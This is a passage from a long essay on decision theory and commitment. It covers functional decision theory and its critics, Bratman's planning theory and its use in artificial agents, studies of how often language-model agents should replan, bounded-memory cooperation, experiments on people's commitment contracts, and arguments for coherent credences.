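Functional decision theory starts from the idea that a decision procedure is like a calculation. Two working calculators on opposite sides of the world will both give 7,336 for 6,288 + 1,048, although neither affects the other. If the driver predicts by modelling how the agent decides, her model and the agent are like the two calculators. The agent should therefore ask what would happen if this calculation came out one way or the other, wherever anyone performs it. In symbols, it chooses the action a that gives the highest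 value of

E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

Here E is expected value, V is the utility the agent will get, P is the agent's credences, x is what it has observed, and G is a map of what depends on what, including what depends on the results of calculations. FDT(P, G, x) is the output of the agent's procedure. The "do" means setting that output to a, changing everything that depends on it and leaving everything else the same. In causal decision theory the agent sets only its physical act, so the driver's prediction doesn't change.

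In the city, the agent first supposes that the output is "refuse". The driver would then probably have predicted a refusal and driven off, which gives 10,000. If the output is "pay", the result is 989,010, so the agent pays without being forced to. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that such agents don't need binding precommitments, because they always act as they would have committed themselves to act.

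They argue that if it is rational to commit to something, it should also be rational to behave predictably as though one had. Parfit rejects this step, but their theory gives more support for it than Gauthier's did. Gauthier held that paying is rational because it comes from a good disposition, whereas they hold that paying is itself the better option once the agent takes into account that the driver's prediction depends on the same calculation. For the same reason, they don't have to defend burning the manuscripts, since no one predicted it and nothing good depends on it.

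In the coffee break, the theory also leads the agent to stop after one episode. She reasons that if her procedure outputs "watch another" and her earlier self could foresee this, she would have watched nothing, which even now is the result she likes least. But suppose a colleague had put on the first episode, and no earlier choice depended on what she would do next. She would then watch the second episode, and a commitment device would have helped her earlier self.

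Updateless decision theory, a close relative, has the agent choose a policy, a rule that assigns a response to everything it might learn. The agent picks the policy that looked best before it learned anything. Meacham's cohesive rule, which saves Eve from Satan's apple, works similarly. Such an agent can still learn from experience. If it expected to prefer avocado sandwiches but then found that it prefers hummus, it eats hummus. The policy that looked best from the start was to eat whichever it turned out to prefer.

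### Blackmail and the bomb

Schwarz (2018), in *On Functional Decision Theory*, calls some of the theory's recommendations insane. Suppose a blackmailer threatens to ruin someone unless they make a single payment of $1. The blackmailer is extremely reliable at predicting who will pay, and the victim is certain that nothing like this will happen again. Functional decision theory recommends refusing, because people who refuse rarely get blackmailed. Schwarz thinks this is irrelevant to someone who is already being blackmailed.

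Yudkowsky and Soares recommend refusing blackmail only when refusing costs less on average than paying. In their example, the blackmailer demands $1,000 and can do $1,000,000 of damage. If there is a 0.09% chance that the blackmailer will mistake a refuser for someone who would pay, refusing costs $900 on average, so their agent refuses. If the chance is above 0.1%, their agent pays.

They also argue that their agents end up richer. According to Schwarz, this depends on which people are compared. Those who pay do better among people who have already received a blackmail demand, but those who would refuse may do better among everyone who might receive one, because they receive fewer demands. A defender replied in the comments that a refuser will hardly ever face a reliable blackmailer, so refusers still end up richer on average. Schwarz accepted this for purely selfish agents, but thought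 a better test was how well each theory does across a wide range of problems, however those problems came about.

In another of Schwarz's cases, a man knows that having a child would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory recommended not having children, he would probably not exist, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. So the theory recommends having the child, although nothing he does can change the fact that he already exists.

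Schwarz would rather change what agents want. A very proud person may prefer ruin to giving in, and refusing is then rational under the ordinary theory. Blackmailers will leave such people alone too.

*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (MacAskill 2019) introduced the case that has dominated the debate since. An agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn her to death if she takes that box. Right is empty and costs $100 to take. A predictor, now long dead, simulated the agent and put the bomb in Left only because the simulation led the predictor to expect that she would take Right. The predictor makes one mistake in a trillion trillion cases. The agent is the last person in the universe, so her choice can't influence anyone else. Functional decision theory recommends taking Left. MacAskill thinks any acceptable theory must satisfy Guaranteed Payoffs,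 which requires an agent who is certain what each option will bring to choose the one that brings the most utility.

Demski, a researcher who defends updateless decision theory, replies that we should judge a policy by the odds before anyone sees the boxes. An agent who would take Left almost certainly saves $100 and runs a one in 10²⁴ risk of death. That is a good trade for anyone who values their life at less than $10²⁶, and people take far greater risks for less when they cross a road. Demski compares the objection that the agent now sees the bomb to a gambler's complaint about a good bet after losing it.

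But unlike a gambler who has lost and can't take the bet back, the agent can still take Right and live. Demski's position has to be that she shouldn't, because agents who would take Right nearly always find a bomb. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) also bases its defence on this dependence between the predictor and the agent. One can accept this dependence and still think it gives no reason to burn to death once the prediction has gone wrong.

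Another defender, replying alongside Demski, noticed that MacAskill doesn't say what the simulation saw. If it saw no bomb, it took Left. An agent who does see a bomb then knows that the predictor made a mistake, and even updateless decision theory lets her take Right. If the simulation did see a bomb, she can't tell whether she is the simulation or the real person. A selfish person would take Right to be safe, since only the real one can burn. Updateless decision theory doesn't allow this selfishness, because it makes an agent care equally about all its copies. The defender regarded that as a problem for people, but not for AI systems, which need not have selfish values.

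MacAskill keeps causal decision theory as the standard but applies it to characters and rules as well as acts. The theory can then recommend being the sort of person who pays the driver while still counting the payment as irrational. This extends Parfit's position to everything one can evaluate. It fits the bomb case better than functional decision theory does, but a rational agent in the desert would still need a way to bind itself to paying.

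### Two agents that will not give way

Writers on the web forum LessWrong, where much of this theory developed, often reduce it to the rule that one should act as if one had already made every commitment that would have helped. But when two people both follow this rule, the result may depend on who is more stubborn.

Suppose two agents will share $10 if they can agree on a split, and otherwise get nothing. If one has committed itself to taking $9, the other does better to accept $1 than to refuse. So each wants to commit first, but if both commit to $9, they both get nothing. In this kind of commitment race, knowing more can leave an agent worse off. An agent that works out what the other will demand before settling its own demand may have to give in, when it would have done better to commit early without working that out.

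One defence is to decide on a fair share and make it unprofitable to ask for more. An agent that considers $5 fair can accept a demand for $6 with a probability just below 5/6. The demand is then worth slightly less than 5/6 × $6 = $5 to the other agent, which would have done better to ask for $5. But when an agent does demand $6, both agents get nothing slightly more than a sixth of the time.

This works against an agent that chooses its demand by considering how others will respond. It doesn't deter one that settled on $6 without considering their responses. Two agents may also disagree about what is fair. Defenders of these theories disagree about whether there is a general solution. Until someone finds one, an agent that always acts as if committed can't be sure of doing better than one that sometimes backs down.

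### Without commitment, or with commitment built in?

By Elster's definition, the functional agent in the city has not bound itself, because it removed none of its options and could still walk past the cash machine. But it does what a bound agent would do. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as “commitment theory”* (2026) proposes that people who dislike the theory can get the same results by making a single commitment now to do whatever it would have been good to commit to. They can then pay even if they still consider the payment irrational. The post compares this to resolving to get up early, and leaves open whether anyone could keep such a resolution when facing the bomb.

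This seems a fair description, since the agent still relies on commitments but has made them all at once. That is still an advantage, because ordinary commitment devices cost money and have to be set up in advance, and a hitchhiker in the desert may have neither the money nor the time.

The agent can't make others believe it by itself. If the driver's predictions were only 50% accurate, the disposition to pay would be worth 499,500 and the disposition to refuse 500,000, so functional decision theory would recommend refusing. The agent would then gain from a device that let the driver see that it was going to pay. Schelling's prisoner is in the same position if his kidnapper can't read his mind, so he still needs something to confess.

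### What the agent has to compute

To use the formula, the agent needs the map G of what depends on its calculation. Yudkowsky and Soares say working out such a map from observation is perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. MacAskill doubts that there is always a map to find. His example is a foreign calculator that prints a minus sign exactly when an ordinary one doesn't. The two machines perform the same calculation if the foreign convention reverses the sign's meaning, and different calculations if the sign has its usual meaning. MacAskill thinks nothing in the machines themselves determines which interpretation is right, so there is also no fact about whether a predictor is running the agent's procedure.

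Many predictors would not be running the agent's decision procedure. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor has put $1,000,000 in a closed box only if she expects the agent to take that box alone and leave a visible $1,000 behind. MacAskill supposes that she bases her prediction on the agent's nationality, because Scots tend to take one box and the English two. The theory then seems to treat the connection as a mere correlation and recommend taking both boxes, even though the appeal of taking one box was a large part of the case for the theory. Demski is not sure that an agent should take only one box against such a crude predictor.

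The agent must also suppose something impossible. What a procedure outputs for a given input is a mathematical fact. If the output is "pay", then the claim that it is "refuse" is a mathematical falsehood, like 6,288 + 1,048 = 7,337. Schwarz points out that anything follows from a mathematical falsehood, including that the driver rescues people who refuse. The problem is especially serious for an ideally rational agent, because it is logically omniscient and already knows what its procedure will output, so the probability laws give it no coherent credences for what would happen if the output were different.

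Yudkowsky and Soares answer that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false. But mathematicians can do this only because they are not logically omniscient. Demski sees progress in logical induction, a method of assigning credences to mathematical claims that the agent has not yet settled, but it has not yet produced the suppositions that functional decision theory needs. Demski also suspects that causal decision theory will run into the same problem, since physics is mathematical too. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, complains that functional decision theory is too vague to recommend anything and that its supposed recommendations are wrong. The first complaint is harder to answer, because nobody can follow a formula without knowing how to evaluate it, whereas some people are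 willing to accept the strange recommendations.

Even with the map, the calculations would be too long for a real agent. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that no realistic agent could compare all its possible actions, and they study an idealised agent because they expect limited versions to have similar strengths and weaknesses. MacAskill is less hopeful, thinks no human brain could run any of these theories from moment to moment, and uses rough rules instead. On this view, the best procedure for a real agent depends on the world it lives in and on how much computing it can do.

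## What do commitments do for agents that cannot think everything through?

The commitments discussed so far protect an agent from a later choice that its earlier self disliked or that other people feared. Commitments also let an agent with limited time and computing power avoid working out again a question it has already settled. The philosopher Bratman (1987) built a theory of intention around this idea in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*.

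Suppose a woman decides on Sunday to take the 8:10 train to a meeting on Thursday. On Bratman's theory, she now has an intention, which is more than a desire to get there and a belief that the train will take her. Unless something intervenes, the intention will control what she does on Thursday morning. It has inertia, so she won't compare the train with the car again every evening. It also guides her further thinking. She has to work out how to get from the station to the meeting, and she turns down a breakfast that would make her miss the train.

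Her plan is partial: she can settle on the train now and decide about the taxi later. But she has to fill in the missing steps in time, and her plans have to be consistent, meaning that she could carry them all out together if her beliefs are true.

Bratman thinks people need plans because they have little time to deliberate when they have to act, and because they have to coordinate with other people and with their own later activities. The first reason would not apply to an agent without limits, which could work out the best action at every moment without time or effort. It might still need plans for coordination, since a colleague meeting the 8:10 train needs to know that the agent will be on it.

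### A design for artificial agents

*Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) turned the theory into a design for artificial agents, in which plans limit how much further reasoning the agent has to do. For example, a delivery robot might intend to bring a parcel to the third floor by noon. One part of the program looks for ways to complete this plan, such as the lift or the stairs. Another part looks for opportunities, such as a second parcel waiting in the basement. A filter then checks whether each option is compatible with the robot's existing plans. The robot weighs the options that pass and normally drops the rest without weighing them. This saves effort as long as checking compatibility is easier than working out which option is best.

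Some incompatible options deserve attention anyway, so the design includes an override, a quick test for events that justify reopening a plan, such as a fire alarm. If the override is too sensitive, the robot keeps stopping to consider options that it then rejects, a tendency Bratman and colleagues called caution. They used boldness for the opposite tendency, in which the override isn't sensitive enough and the robot ignores options it would have chosen. Even a well-designed robot will occasionally make both kinds of mistake, because it can't tell which options deserve careful thought without first thinking about them.

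Researchers developed this into a family of programs called belief-desire-intention agents, in which an intention stays in force until some rule releases it. *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (2026), a review that compares these older programs with agents built on language models, notes that for a line in a task list to work as an intention, the system also has to record why the commitment is still active and what would end it.

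### Is this just stubbornness?

If driving has become the better way to reach the meeting, the woman's decision on Sunday to take the train seems to give her no reason to do so. Otherwise, people could give themselves a reason to do anything just by deciding to do it. So an agent who sticks to a plan against her present reasons looks merely stubborn.

Bratman agrees that an intention is not an extra reason of this kind, but he defends the habit of not reconsidering. Suppose reconsidering takes effort worth 1, and one time in twenty it finds a route that is better by 10. Reconsidering then gains only 0.5 on average, so it isn't worth the effort. If she doesn't reconsider, she will take a worse route than she could have found about one time in twenty. But she has not reasoned badly, because she could have identified those occasions only by reconsidering. If thinking took no effort, she would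 not have this excuse.

This reply works only for someone who doesn't stop to reconsider. Someone who has reconsidered and can see that driving is better has already spent the effort that the habit was supposed to save. Bratman's planner therefore differs from the resolute chooser, who keeps to the plan even after reconsidering it. Parfit's point that a useful disposition can lead to an irrational act is also a weaker objection to Bratman, who mainly defends not reconsidering.

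In a later paper, Bratman argued that this restricted defence is the right one for "reflective, planning agents like us". He conjectured that a designer of artificial planners might do better with an unrestricted version, which judges everything the agent does by the results of its general habits. The unrestricted version seems reasonable for a simple robot, whose designer has to choose one set of rules for every occasion, but less clearly so for an artificial agent that can examine its own plans and notice when one has become a bad idea.

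### Bold and cautious agents in Tileworld

How much an agent should stick to its plans depends on how fast the world changes and how long planning takes. In 1991, the computer scientists David Kinny and Michael Georgeff measured this with a simplified version of Tileworld, a simulated grid that Pollack had helped to develop. Holes open at random places on the grid and later close, and the agent scores points by reaching them in time. Kinny and Georgeff varied how fast the world changed relative to the agent and compared the agent's score with the total it could have scored. They tested a bold agent, which carried out its whole plan before making another, and a cautious agent, which reconsidered after every step.

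Suppose a hole is ten steps away, and making a plan takes as long as two steps. The bold agent plans once and gets there in 12 units of time. The cautious agent plans before each step, so it needs 30. But if the hole closes after four steps, the bold agent walks another six for nothing, while the cautious agent notices at once. If planning took no time, checking would not slow the cautious agent down.

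In the simulations, the bold agent did better when the world changed slowly, because the cautious one wasted time rechecking plans that were still good. When the world changed quickly, the cautious agent could do better, provided that planning took little time. The longer planning took, the greater the advantage of being bold. An agent did better still if it generally kept to its plan but made a new one when its target hole closed or a nearer one opened. This rule is much like the override in the 1988 design.

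So neither policy is rational for limited agents in general. Whether either is rational depends on the environment, how fast the agent thinks and what it can notice without much thought. Tileworld is a very simple environment, with one agent and an obvious score, so it shows which factors matter but doesn't provide settings to copy elsewhere.

### How often should a language model replan?

Most tests of language-model agents pause the environment while the model thinks. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tested agents in three games that continue during that time. The agent crosses a busy road, steers a growing snake towards food, or cooks with a partner. The game advanced each time the model had produced a fixed number of tokens (words or pieces of words). Scores ranged from 0 to 1.

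An agent that reasoned at length and then carried out a plan scored 0.92 when it had 32,000 tokens per move, but only 0.05 when it had 4,000, because the snake had moved by the time the agent worked out where to steer it. A second agent had to answer within each move. The speed of the game didn't affect its score, but the score dropped from 0.89 to 0.15 as the games got harder. Wen and colleagues also ran two models in parallel, one planning and the other making quick moves with access to the unfinished plan. This pair scored 0.58 in the fastest games and 0.50 in the hardest.

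Replanning can hurt an agent's performance even when its environment pauses while it thinks. Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025), in *Learning When to Plan*, had a Llama model with 70 billion parameters search for a target in a network of points and play Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft. They told it never to plan, to plan before every move, or to plan at some interval in between, and ran 100 games for each setting. The model did best at intermediate intervals. In the network search, it retraced its steps most often when it planned before every move.

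Paglieri and colleagues suggest that each new plan can differ from the last for no good reason, so an agent that keeps replanning keeps changing direction. Committing to a plan therefore keeps the agent from acting on a series of unreliable second thoughts, in addition to saving effort, which is the benefit Bratman had in mind. An ideal reasoner would have neither problem, because it would change its plan only when it had learned something relevant.

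Because the model could not reliably follow an instruction to plan only when necessary, Paglieri and colleagues trained a smaller one, with 8 billion parameters. It first imitated games with occasional planning, then practised with a penalty for every token of a plan. In Crafter it scored 0.387, slightly above the untrained larger model's 0.379, and produced 85% less text. Both models date from 2024, so the best planning interval for them is weak evidence about the best one for current models. The reason for having some interval may still hold, since it applies to any planner whose plans vary more than the facts do.

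Some of the trade-off persists in newer models. Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability*, tested three of them, including Gemini 3 Flash, on finding a coin in a building with nine rooms, and two of the three on household tasks. A conservative agent planned only as far as it could see. An aggressive one guessed the rest of the layout, planned all the way to the goal and replanned when a move failed. Both kinds solved about the same number of problems. In the coin search, the aggressive agents made many more failed moves. They needed about 40% fewer calls to the model when given reliable statistics about the layout, but only slightly fewer without them.

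Huang and colleagues recommend the aggressive approach where the agent has good background knowledge and can undo its mistakes, as when clicking through a familiar website. For a laboratory procedure, they would accept the extra calls. They also found that the models treated the statistics almost as facts. The statistics were accurate, so the experiment does not show how badly an aggressive agent would do with wrong ones. *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey of robot and software agents, still lists as an open question how long an agent should act before looking again.

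### Plans that other people rely on

Replanning has a further drawback when others have already arranged things around the old plan. In *Replan, Repair, or Edit?*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took 500 travel itineraries and made one flight, hotel or attraction in each unavailable. In 125 of them, no valid repair was possible, and the correct response was to say so. A system that replanned the whole trip with Gemini and a constraint solver got 97.0% of the cases right, and a repair program that used no language model got 96.8%. But in its successful repairs, the repair program changed one item on average and kept 93% of the itinerary, while replanning changed between six and seven items and kept 65%. When several things went wrong at once, replanning with Gemini had the highest success rate.

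Tewari (2026), in *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon*, works out when each response is best. Repair gets more expensive, and its result gets worse, as more of the plan is damaged, while the cost of a fresh plan stays the same. There is therefore usually a threshold of damage below which the agent should repair the plan. Above it, the agent should start again, or give up if even a fresh plan would not be worth its cost. The model also puts a price on each change, to represent the trouble it causes other people. The costs of one cancelled flight might look like this:

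| | Repair the plan | Make a new plan |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking | 2 | 5 |
| A worse trip | 4 | 0 |
| Changes for other people | 1 | 4 |
| Total | 7 | 9 |

Here the agent should repair the plan. If thinking took no time or effort, the totals would be 5 and 4, and the agent should make a new plan. It should also make a new plan if nobody else were affected, since the totals would then be 6 and 5.

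The threshold also depends on the plan's structure. If ten steps each depend on the one before, a failure at a random step puts an average of 5.5 steps in doubt, counting the one that failed, compared with only one if the steps are independent. So an agent should abandon a long chain of steps sooner than a collection of separate errands.

Tewari also proves that an agent that can replan without effort should keep its old plan only for the sake of others who rely on it. This fits the earlier discussion of ideal agents, whose most practical reasons for binding themselves also came from other people. When replanning takes effort, an agent's best policy can be to continue with a plan it would never choose if it were starting over, which would seem stubborn to an observer who ignored that effort.

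### A short memory as a commitment

A limit can also serve as a commitment, even if nobody planned it that way. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. The table gives the first player's payoff, then the second's.

| | Second cooperates | Second defects |
|---|---|---|
| First cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| First defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose two players play 100 rounds of the prisoners' dilemma and both know it. In the last round, each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Since nothing they do in round 99 can change that, they should defect in round 99 too, and so on back to the start. Two unlimited players each end up with 100 points, when they could have had 300 by cooperating throughout. Neyman proved in *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985) that players who still maximise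 their utility can cooperate if the complexity of their strategies is limited.

He represented a strategy as a simple machine with a fixed number of internal states. Each state determines the machine's next move, and the other player's move determines which state comes next. A machine needs only two states to cooperate until the other player defects and then defect forever. The best response to this machine is to cooperate for 99 rounds and defect in the last, which earns 301. But that requires counting to 100, which takes a machine 100 states.

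A machine with 99 states that is going to defect against a cooperative partner must do so by round 99, because by then it has entered every state it will ever reach. If it defects in round 99, it gains 1 point in that round but loses 2 in the last, for a total of 299, whereas cooperating throughout earns 300. So two of the two-state machines can cooperate for the whole game, and neither player can gain by switching to another machine with fewer than 100 states.

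Neyman's theorem goes well beyond this example. *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata*, a later survey by Neyman, states it for machines with many more states than there are rounds. The number of states can be as large as the number of rounds raised to any fixed power, and the players can still earn almost the full reward for cooperating if the game is long enough. They can do this by using up each other's memory, for example with a long random pattern of opening moves that both have to remember. A more general theorem in the survey shows that only one of the two players needs to be limited in this way. If both machines can grow exponentially with the number of rounds, the players go back to defecting in every round.

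The short memory works like the prisoner's confession in Schelling's kidnapping story. It removes a chance to gain by betrayal that the other side would otherwise expect the player to take, and the player needs no resolve to make it work. It works only because the limit is fixed and both players know about it. Real partners often can't check whether such a limit holds.

The result also depends on a fixed limit on memory, not just a preference for using less of it. Rubinstein (1986), in *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied players who want the highest average payoff and, among machines that achieve it, prefer the one with the fewest states. His game never ends, which usually makes cooperation easier, but he showed that cooperation cannot be the outcome. A player who never has to punish anyone can save a state by dropping the punishment, and the other player can then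 defect safely.

### What happens when people bind themselves

People can also choose limits deliberately, and experiments have measured how many do and what they gain. In 2002, Dan Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch published a study of 99 professionals on an executive course at MIT who had to write three short papers. One class was given evenly spaced deadlines. Students in the other could set their own, with a penalty of 1% of the grade for each day late. An early deadline gave these students nothing but added pressure, since they could hand in papers early anyway. Still, 68% of them committed to one, according to John's review of such studies in *When Commitment Fails* (2018).

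The class with imposed deadlines got somewhat better grades. Each class had its own rules, so other differences between the classes may have contributed. But Ariely and Wertenbroch found the same order in a second study, in which they paid 60 students to proofread three texts. Students with evenly spaced deadlines found the most errors, followed by those who chose their own deadlines, then those with a single deadline at the end. People seem to have known that they needed deadlines but not exactly when to set them.

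Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin (2006) offered bank customers in the Philippines a savings account they could not withdraw from until they reached a date or an amount they had chosen. The account paid no extra interest. Of those who got the offer, 28% opened one, and after a year the average savings of everyone who got the offer had risen by 81% relative to the control group. But John reports that half of those who opened an account made no deposits after the first, and that only six of the 62 who chose an amount as their goal reached it within the year.

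Xavier Giné, Karlan and Jonathan Zinman (2010) offered smokers in the Philippines an account whose balance they would lose if they failed a nicotine test six months later. Only 11% signed up, but the offer raised the pass rate among everyone who received it by 3 percentage points. If the offer affected only those who accepted, it made them about 27 percentage points more likely to pass (3 divided by 0.11). Since 34% of them passed, most of those who passed would probably have kept smoking without the account. The other 66% failed and lost an average of 277 pesos.

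John's own trial, also in the Philippines, used a stricter savings account. All 913 participants made a savings plan for an upcoming expense and received an ordinary account with a small opening balance. She offered half of them a contract to pay in a fixed amount every week or two, with a penalty for default that they chose themselves. Another quarter were offered the option to block withdrawals until they reached their goal, as in the earlier study. The rest got no further offer.

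Of the people offered the instalment contract, 27% signed it. By their target dates, it had raised average savings across the whole group, including those who declined, by 429 pesos, or about three days' wages. The account that only blocked withdrawals attracted 42% but raised average savings by only 148 pesos. However, 55% of those who signed the stricter instalment contract defaulted and paid a penalty of 150 to 300 pesos, roughly a day's wage. More than half of these defaults came right after the account opened, so most of the defaulters had not saved much.

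John thinks many of them chose a penalty that was too small. Suppose someone expects the temptation to skip a deposit to be worth 100 pesos, so she sets a penalty of 150. If the temptation turns out to be worth 200, she skips the deposit and pays the penalty too. A penalty of 250 would have made her save, and without a contract she would have paid nothing, so even a slight misjudgment of her own self-control can leave her worse off than if she had made no commitment.

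Bad luck explains the defaults less well, because unexpected expenses should stop people at many different points in their plans, whereas most of John's savers either stopped at once or finished. She also estimated how well people understood their own problem by combining a measure of their time-inconsistency with how tempted they said they felt. Those who understood it better were less likely to sign, but when they did, they chose larger penalties and defaulted less often. Because this measure is indirect, the results support her explanation but don't prove it.

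Her review suggests that it is common for people to break such contracts. It covers only commitments with no added benefit.

| What people committed to | Share of those offered who accepted | Share of those who kept to it |
|---|---|---|
| Saving a future tax refund | 37% | 43% |
| Never going 14 days without visiting the gym | 12% | 63% |
| Prepaid doctor's visits for high blood pressure | about 14% | 34% |
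| Payments that depend on being sober | 49% if free, 32% if costly | 63% |

Failing to keep a commitment doesn't always mean a person was wrong to make it. A smoker who cuts down for five months and then fails the test may still be better off. Commitments also differ in cost, since a saver with a blocked account can't reach her money for a time, while a smoker who fails the test loses the money for good.

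### Does wanting a commitment show self-knowledge?

Economists have often taken demand for commitment as a sign that people know they lack self-control. Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019), in *Who Chooses Commitment?*, tested this with 1,248 members of an American gym. Each person chose between $80 with no conditions and $80 only if they visited the gym at least 8, 12 or 16 times in the next four weeks. The conditional option never pays more, so it makes sense only as a commitment. Even so, 64% chose it for 8 visits, 49% for 12 and 32% for 16.

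Carrera and colleagues also offered people $80 on condition that they went to the gym fewer than 8, 12 or 16 times. Between 27% and 34% chose that as well. A few people may want help to exercise less, but about half of those who took a contract to go more often also took one to go less often. Self-control does not easily explain both choices. The researchers checked whether participants had misread the question or stopped paying attention, and concluded that they had not. They think many people misjudge what such an offer is worth to them.

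The participants did show some self-knowledge when asked to value a payment for each gym visit. Someone who expects to visit the gym eight times should value an extra $1 per visit at about $8. If she is willing to pay more than that, she presumably also values the push to go. By this measure, participants valued an extra visit by their future selves at between $1.78 and $3.00. But those who valued the push more were no more likely to choose a commitment contract.

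In another part of the experiment, some participants saw how often they had gone in the past and learned that members tend to overestimate how often they will go. This made them less likely to choose a contract to go more. People who understand their weakness may rightly fear the penalty, as John's results also suggest, so this effect alone would not show that the other participants were mistaken about commitment. The contracts to exercise less are better evidence of error, because knowing that one is lazy gives no reason to sign them.

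People randomly assigned the conditional $80 for 12 visits made about 3.5 more visits over the four weeks than they otherwise would have. Carrera and colleagues then fitted a model of present bias, in which participants on average multiplied the value of anything later by 0.55 but believed that they multiplied it by 0.84. Using the model, they estimated that those who signed a contract lost the equivalent of $8 to $19 each, depending on the contract. Some missed the target and lost the $80. Others put off going and then crowded their visits into the last days, which is a worse way to exercise than spreading them out.

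These losses depend on the model and on this type of contract, so they don't show that commitment devices are usually harmful. But they fit the record of broken commitments in John's review, and they help explain why so many people in experiments accept contracts that Laibson's calculations suggest they should refuse. To choose a good commitment, people have to predict their own behaviour and how the contract will change it, which takes the kind of foresight and calculation that limited agents lack. Carrera and colleagues estimate that a plain subsidy of $7.54 per visit would work better, and people can benefit from it without predicting their own behaviour.

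## Why hold a limited agent to an ideal standard?

The gym members who signed up both to exercise more and to exercise less were not ideally rational, but no one is. A defender of the ideal has to show what is wrong with incoherence to justify criticizing people for it when they can't avoid it entirely. The usual arguments appeal to bets that are sure to lose, needlessly inaccurate beliefs and circular preferences. These arguments are strongest when an agent can repair its beliefs without time or effort, but a limited agent needs both.

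A market trader might have a credence of 0.6 that it will rain on Saturday and also 0.6 that it won't, because she formed the first while looking at the clouds and the second while remembering a forecast of dry weather, and has never compared them. The laws of probability require the two to add up to 1.

### Two bets that lose in any weather

Suppose the trader has credence 0.6 that it will rain and 0.6 that it will stay dry, and her credences are also her fair prices. She will pay a bookmaker 0.60 for a ticket that pays 1 if it rains, and another 0.60 for a ticket that pays 1 if it stays dry. Exactly one ticket will pay, so she spends 1.20 and gets back 1. The bookmaker makes 0.20 without knowing anything about the weather. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book. If her credences were both 0.4, the bookmaker would buy both tickets from her for 0.80, and she would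 have to pay out 1.

In 1937 the mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that anyone who buys and sells bets at incoherent prices is open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees them a loss. Two proofs from 1955 established the converse, that anyone whose prices are coherent is safe from a Dutch book. The argument for coherence needs both results, because coherence would be no protection if bookmakers could also make a Dutch book against coherent agents.

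Even if the trader refuses to gamble, she can lose money the same way in ordinary business. Suppose she pays one wholesaler 0.60 for umbrellas that will bring in 1 if it rains and nothing otherwise, and pays another 0.60 for sunhats that will bring in 1 if it doesn't rain and nothing otherwise. She again loses 0.20 whatever the weather, although neither wholesaler knows about the other or means her any harm.

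Some defenders, including the philosophers David Christensen and Brian Skyrms, think the lost money is only a symptom. The two tickets together amount to 1 in cash, but the trader values them at 1.20. On this view, her fault is putting two values on the same thing, and she would be at fault even if she never met a bookmaker.

In *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, Hedden (2012) objects that the argument assumes too much about how credences set prices. Expected utility theory is supposed to govern all her choices, including her bets. If she buys the rain ticket for 0.60, she gains 0.40 if it rains and loses 0.60 if it doesn't, so her expected gain is 0.6 × 0.40 − 0.6 × 0.60 = −0.12, and she should refuse. The most she will pay for either ticket is 0.50, so the pair costs her at most 1 and returns 1. She is still incoherent, but this bookmaker can't guarantee her a loss. Hedden also constructs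 a larger set of incoherent credences that provably never leads to a Dutch book.

One reply is that having a credence of 0.6 just means regarding 0.60 as a fair price. Hedden prefers one rule for all actions to a special rule for bets. He thinks the objection also works against the version about inconsistent values, but that seems doubtful. If the trader uses the same formula to value 60 cents in her pocket, which she has whether it rains or not, she gets 0.6 × 0.60 + 0.6 × 0.60 = 0.72. If she leaves the weather out of it, she gets 0.60. She still puts two values on the same money, even though she has escaped the sure loss.

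When thinking takes effort, the argument doesn't always give her a reason to search for credences that conflict. Repairing two credences is easy once she has noticed the conflict, but finding them among thousands of others may take a lot of effort. If there is one chance in a hundred that anyone will ever sell her both tickets, her expected loss is 0.002, and she shouldn't search if she would pay 0.01 to avoid the effort. If the tickets pay 1,000 each, the expected loss is 2, and she should search.

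### Beliefs that are less accurate than they could be

In 1998, the philosopher James Joyce developed an argument in which credences are scored by their distance from the truth, with no mention of bets. A true claim counts as 1 and a false one as 0. One way to calculate the score is to square each distance and add up the results.

| Credence in rain, in no rain | Error if it rains | Error if it stays dry |
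|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.6 | 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52 | 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 |
| 0.6, 0.4 | 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32 | 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72 |

The trader would be more accurate with 0.5 and 0.5 whatever happens on Saturday, and she can work this out on Friday. More generally, every incoherent set of credences has a coherent alternative that is more accurate in every possible case, and no coherent set has such an alternative.

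This depends on how one measures error. If we add up the distances without squaring them, credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain have a total error of 1 whether or not it rains, and so do credences of 0.5 and 0.5. Defenders reject that measure because it rewards exaggeration. A forecaster with a credence of 0.6 in rain and 0.4 in no rain would expect an error of 0.48 from reporting 0.6 for rain, but only 0.40 from reporting 1. Under the squared measure, the forecaster expects the least error from reporting 0.6. This is a good reason to square the distances, though a critic can say that the argument already assumes that the forecaster's coherent credences are acceptable.

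The effort of thinking weakens this argument in a different way. The trader knows that 0.5 and 0.5 would be a very small improvement, but she doesn't know whether those numbers fit her evidence. Perhaps the clouds are a better guide than the forecast, and she should have 0.6 and 0.4. Those credences are also coherent, but they do worse than her present ones if the day is dry. To choose well, she has to weigh the clouds against the forecast, which is the thinking she skipped.

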